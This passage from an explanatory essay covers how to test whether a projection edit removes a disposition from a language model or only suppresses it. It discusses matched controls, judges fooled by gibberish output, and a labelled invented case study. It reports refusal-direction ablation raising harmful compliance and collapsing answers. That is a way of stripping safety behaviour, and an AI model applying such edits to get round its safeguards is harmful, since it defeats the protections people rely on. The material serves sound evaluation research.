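The name suggests that the filter does the suppressing. But it never shrank a direction by more than about 17%, so after the doubling every deviation came out at least 1.66 times as large as before. The control keeps the centre and gain but drops the filter:

F₀(h) = m + 2(h − m).

Both versions answered the same questions with the same random seeds, for four traits in three models. A judge scored how strongly each answer expressed the trait on a scale from 0 to 100. The average difference between the versions ranged from −4.75 to +5.25 points, and all 12 confidence intervals included zero. The filter therefore had no demonstrated effect on the traits. Since 285 of the 480 pairs of answers still differed in wording, a change in wording alone is poor evidence that a component has its intended effect.

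The same control works for many projection edits. Suppose a developer projects out u and also adds a constant vector c that pushes the model towards leniency, so that h′ = h − (h·u)u + c. The matched control is h + c. If it reduces harshness just as much, the reduction should not be attributed to the projection, because the edit has only pushed the model towards leniency.

### Judges and broken text

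A model can pass a removal test by producing gibberish. For example, gibberish may score perfectly on a test of whether cruelty has been removed, because it doesn't express cruelty. Tests of added behaviour don't have this weakness, since gibberish scores badly on a test of whether kindness has been added.

Dang and Ngo found that after an ordinary projection to remove refusal, half of Gemma-2-9B's answers to harmful requests collapsed into repetition, such as "Here Here Here". When they ran two standard safety classifiers on the same 120 collapsed answers, the HarmBench classifier labeled 1.7% of them harmful and Llama-Guard labeled 98.3% harmful. The two classifiers agreed on fluent answers.

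The disagreement created a false difference between the two projections. According to Llama-Guard, the ordinary projection made the model comply with 64.8% of harmful requests and the corrected one with 18.4%. When the researchers counted collapsed answers as failures, the figures were 15.8% and 17.3%, and the difference was no longer significant. They classified an answer as collapsed if it was at least 200 bytes long and a standard compression program shrank it to less than a fifth of its length.

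The edited models also kept their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. No projection changed accuracy by more than 0.7 points, yet up to 88% of free-form answers to harmless requests were less than half similar to the originals. Stable multiple-choice accuracy can therefore hide large changes in what a model writes. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* likewise finds that multiple-choice MMLU can't fully capture the damage from some unlearning methods. The changed answers weren't necessarily worse, though. In 23 of 24 comparisons, a judge's net preference between the edited and original answers was within ten points of even.

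Combining several scores can stop broken text from scoring well. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the target concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, then takes the harmonic mean. For removal, the first score would measure the absence of the disposition. An answer with 2 for absence, 2 for relevance and 0 for fluency would get 0 overall, but 1.33 with an ordinary average. Wu and colleagues also choose the strength of each edit on one half of the instructions and score it on the other half, so no method benefits from tuning on the final test.

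Automatic judges can still be good enough. *MetaSteer* (2026) compares three judges and finds that their absolute scores differ somewhat but they rank the methods in much the same order. In Gao and colleagues' open-ended tests, the median of three judges correlated at 0.93 with human scores on 180 answers. But Luo and colleagues required their judge to score 0.80 on a measure of agreement with human raters, and it scored only 0.56, so they relied on the human ratings instead. The developer should have people check a sample of answers from every version of the model, including any broken answers, before relying on a judge for the rest.

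### An invented edit put through the plan

Suppose a firm's model became harsh after training on court records. The firm projects one direction out of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and uses a copy of the model from before that training as its reference. The results in this table are invented. Each percentage of harsh answers comes from 500 different questions.

| Test | Edited model | Controls | Reading |
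|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, reports and stories about new cases | 24% harsh | Unedited 60%, use-matched random edit 58%, reference 20% | Large, specific reduction |
| The same cases as court transcripts | 43% harsh | Reference 21% | Against removal |
| New probes for the unedited model's choices | Linear 54%, nonlinear 70% correct | Reference: linear 53%, nonlinear 57% | Reason to suspect a remainder |
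| Refitted direction projected out too | 24% falls to 23% | Random edit leaves 24% | No second direction found |
| Injected dose that adds 20 points of harshness | 0.10 | Reference 0.20, random direction above 0.30 | Later layers still respond strongly |
| Training on 50 strict parking decisions | 24% rises to 55% on other offences | Reference rises from 20% to 31% | Against removal |
| Recognising cruelty in stories | 95% correct | Unedited 96% | No damage found |

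The court transcripts and the fine-tuning show that the harshness was not gone, though the firm would probably have announced that it was if it had stopped after the first row and the refitted direction. Fine-tuning also raised harshness in the reference model, by 11 points, so only part of the edited model's 31-point rise suggests leftover harshness. The nonlinear probe's result is consistent with this explanation but couldn't establish it on its own.

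The firm's tests show that the edit greatly reduces harsh recommendations in ordinary prose, and they found no damage, but they don't show that the disposition is gone.

### Proving absence, and settling for suppression

No finite set of tests can prove that a disposition is absent, even from the reference model. If 300 independent questions produce no harsh answers, the true rate could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate would pass such a test about 5% of the time. That 1% limit applies only to questions like the ones tested. If some trigger appears in none of them, the model could answer harshly at any rate when a question contains it.

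But a claim of removal only compares the edited model with one that never had the disposition, and a developer can estimate how large the difference between them might be. The firm could decide in advance to accept at most five points more harshness than in the reference model. To meet that standard, the whole confidence interval for the difference has to lie below five points, so an interval that merely includes zero isn't enough. The invented result for new cases, 24% against 20%, fails because with 500 questions per model the 95% interval runs from about −1 to +9 points. If the true difference were four points, the firm would need about 13,000 questions per model to show that it was under five.

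That is expensive, and it requires a reference model that many developers don't have. For a disposition that arose in pretraining, the best substitute may be an experiment on a smaller model, where researchers save a copy before creating the disposition. Success on the smaller model would support the method, but the large model could still behave differently.

The other objection is that a developer may need only suppression, for example when the model has one narrow use. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that treating removal and suppression as interchangeable causes confusion about what a method can achieve. A developer who claims only suppression can skip the probes and the fine-tuning, but should still test the model on realistic tasks and in familiar contexts, check for side effects, and repeat these tests whenever the product changes.

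The evidence therefore has to match the claim, as Gao and colleagues also argue for steering. They accept a comparison with random directions as evidence that a score changed. Before anyone claims control over what a model writes, they ask for open-ended answers, judged separately from the multiple-choice scores. A company that lets customers train the model further needs the fine-tuning test, whatever it calls the edit. If it publishes the weights, it should also assume that somebody will try the injections, prompts and training that it didn't test.
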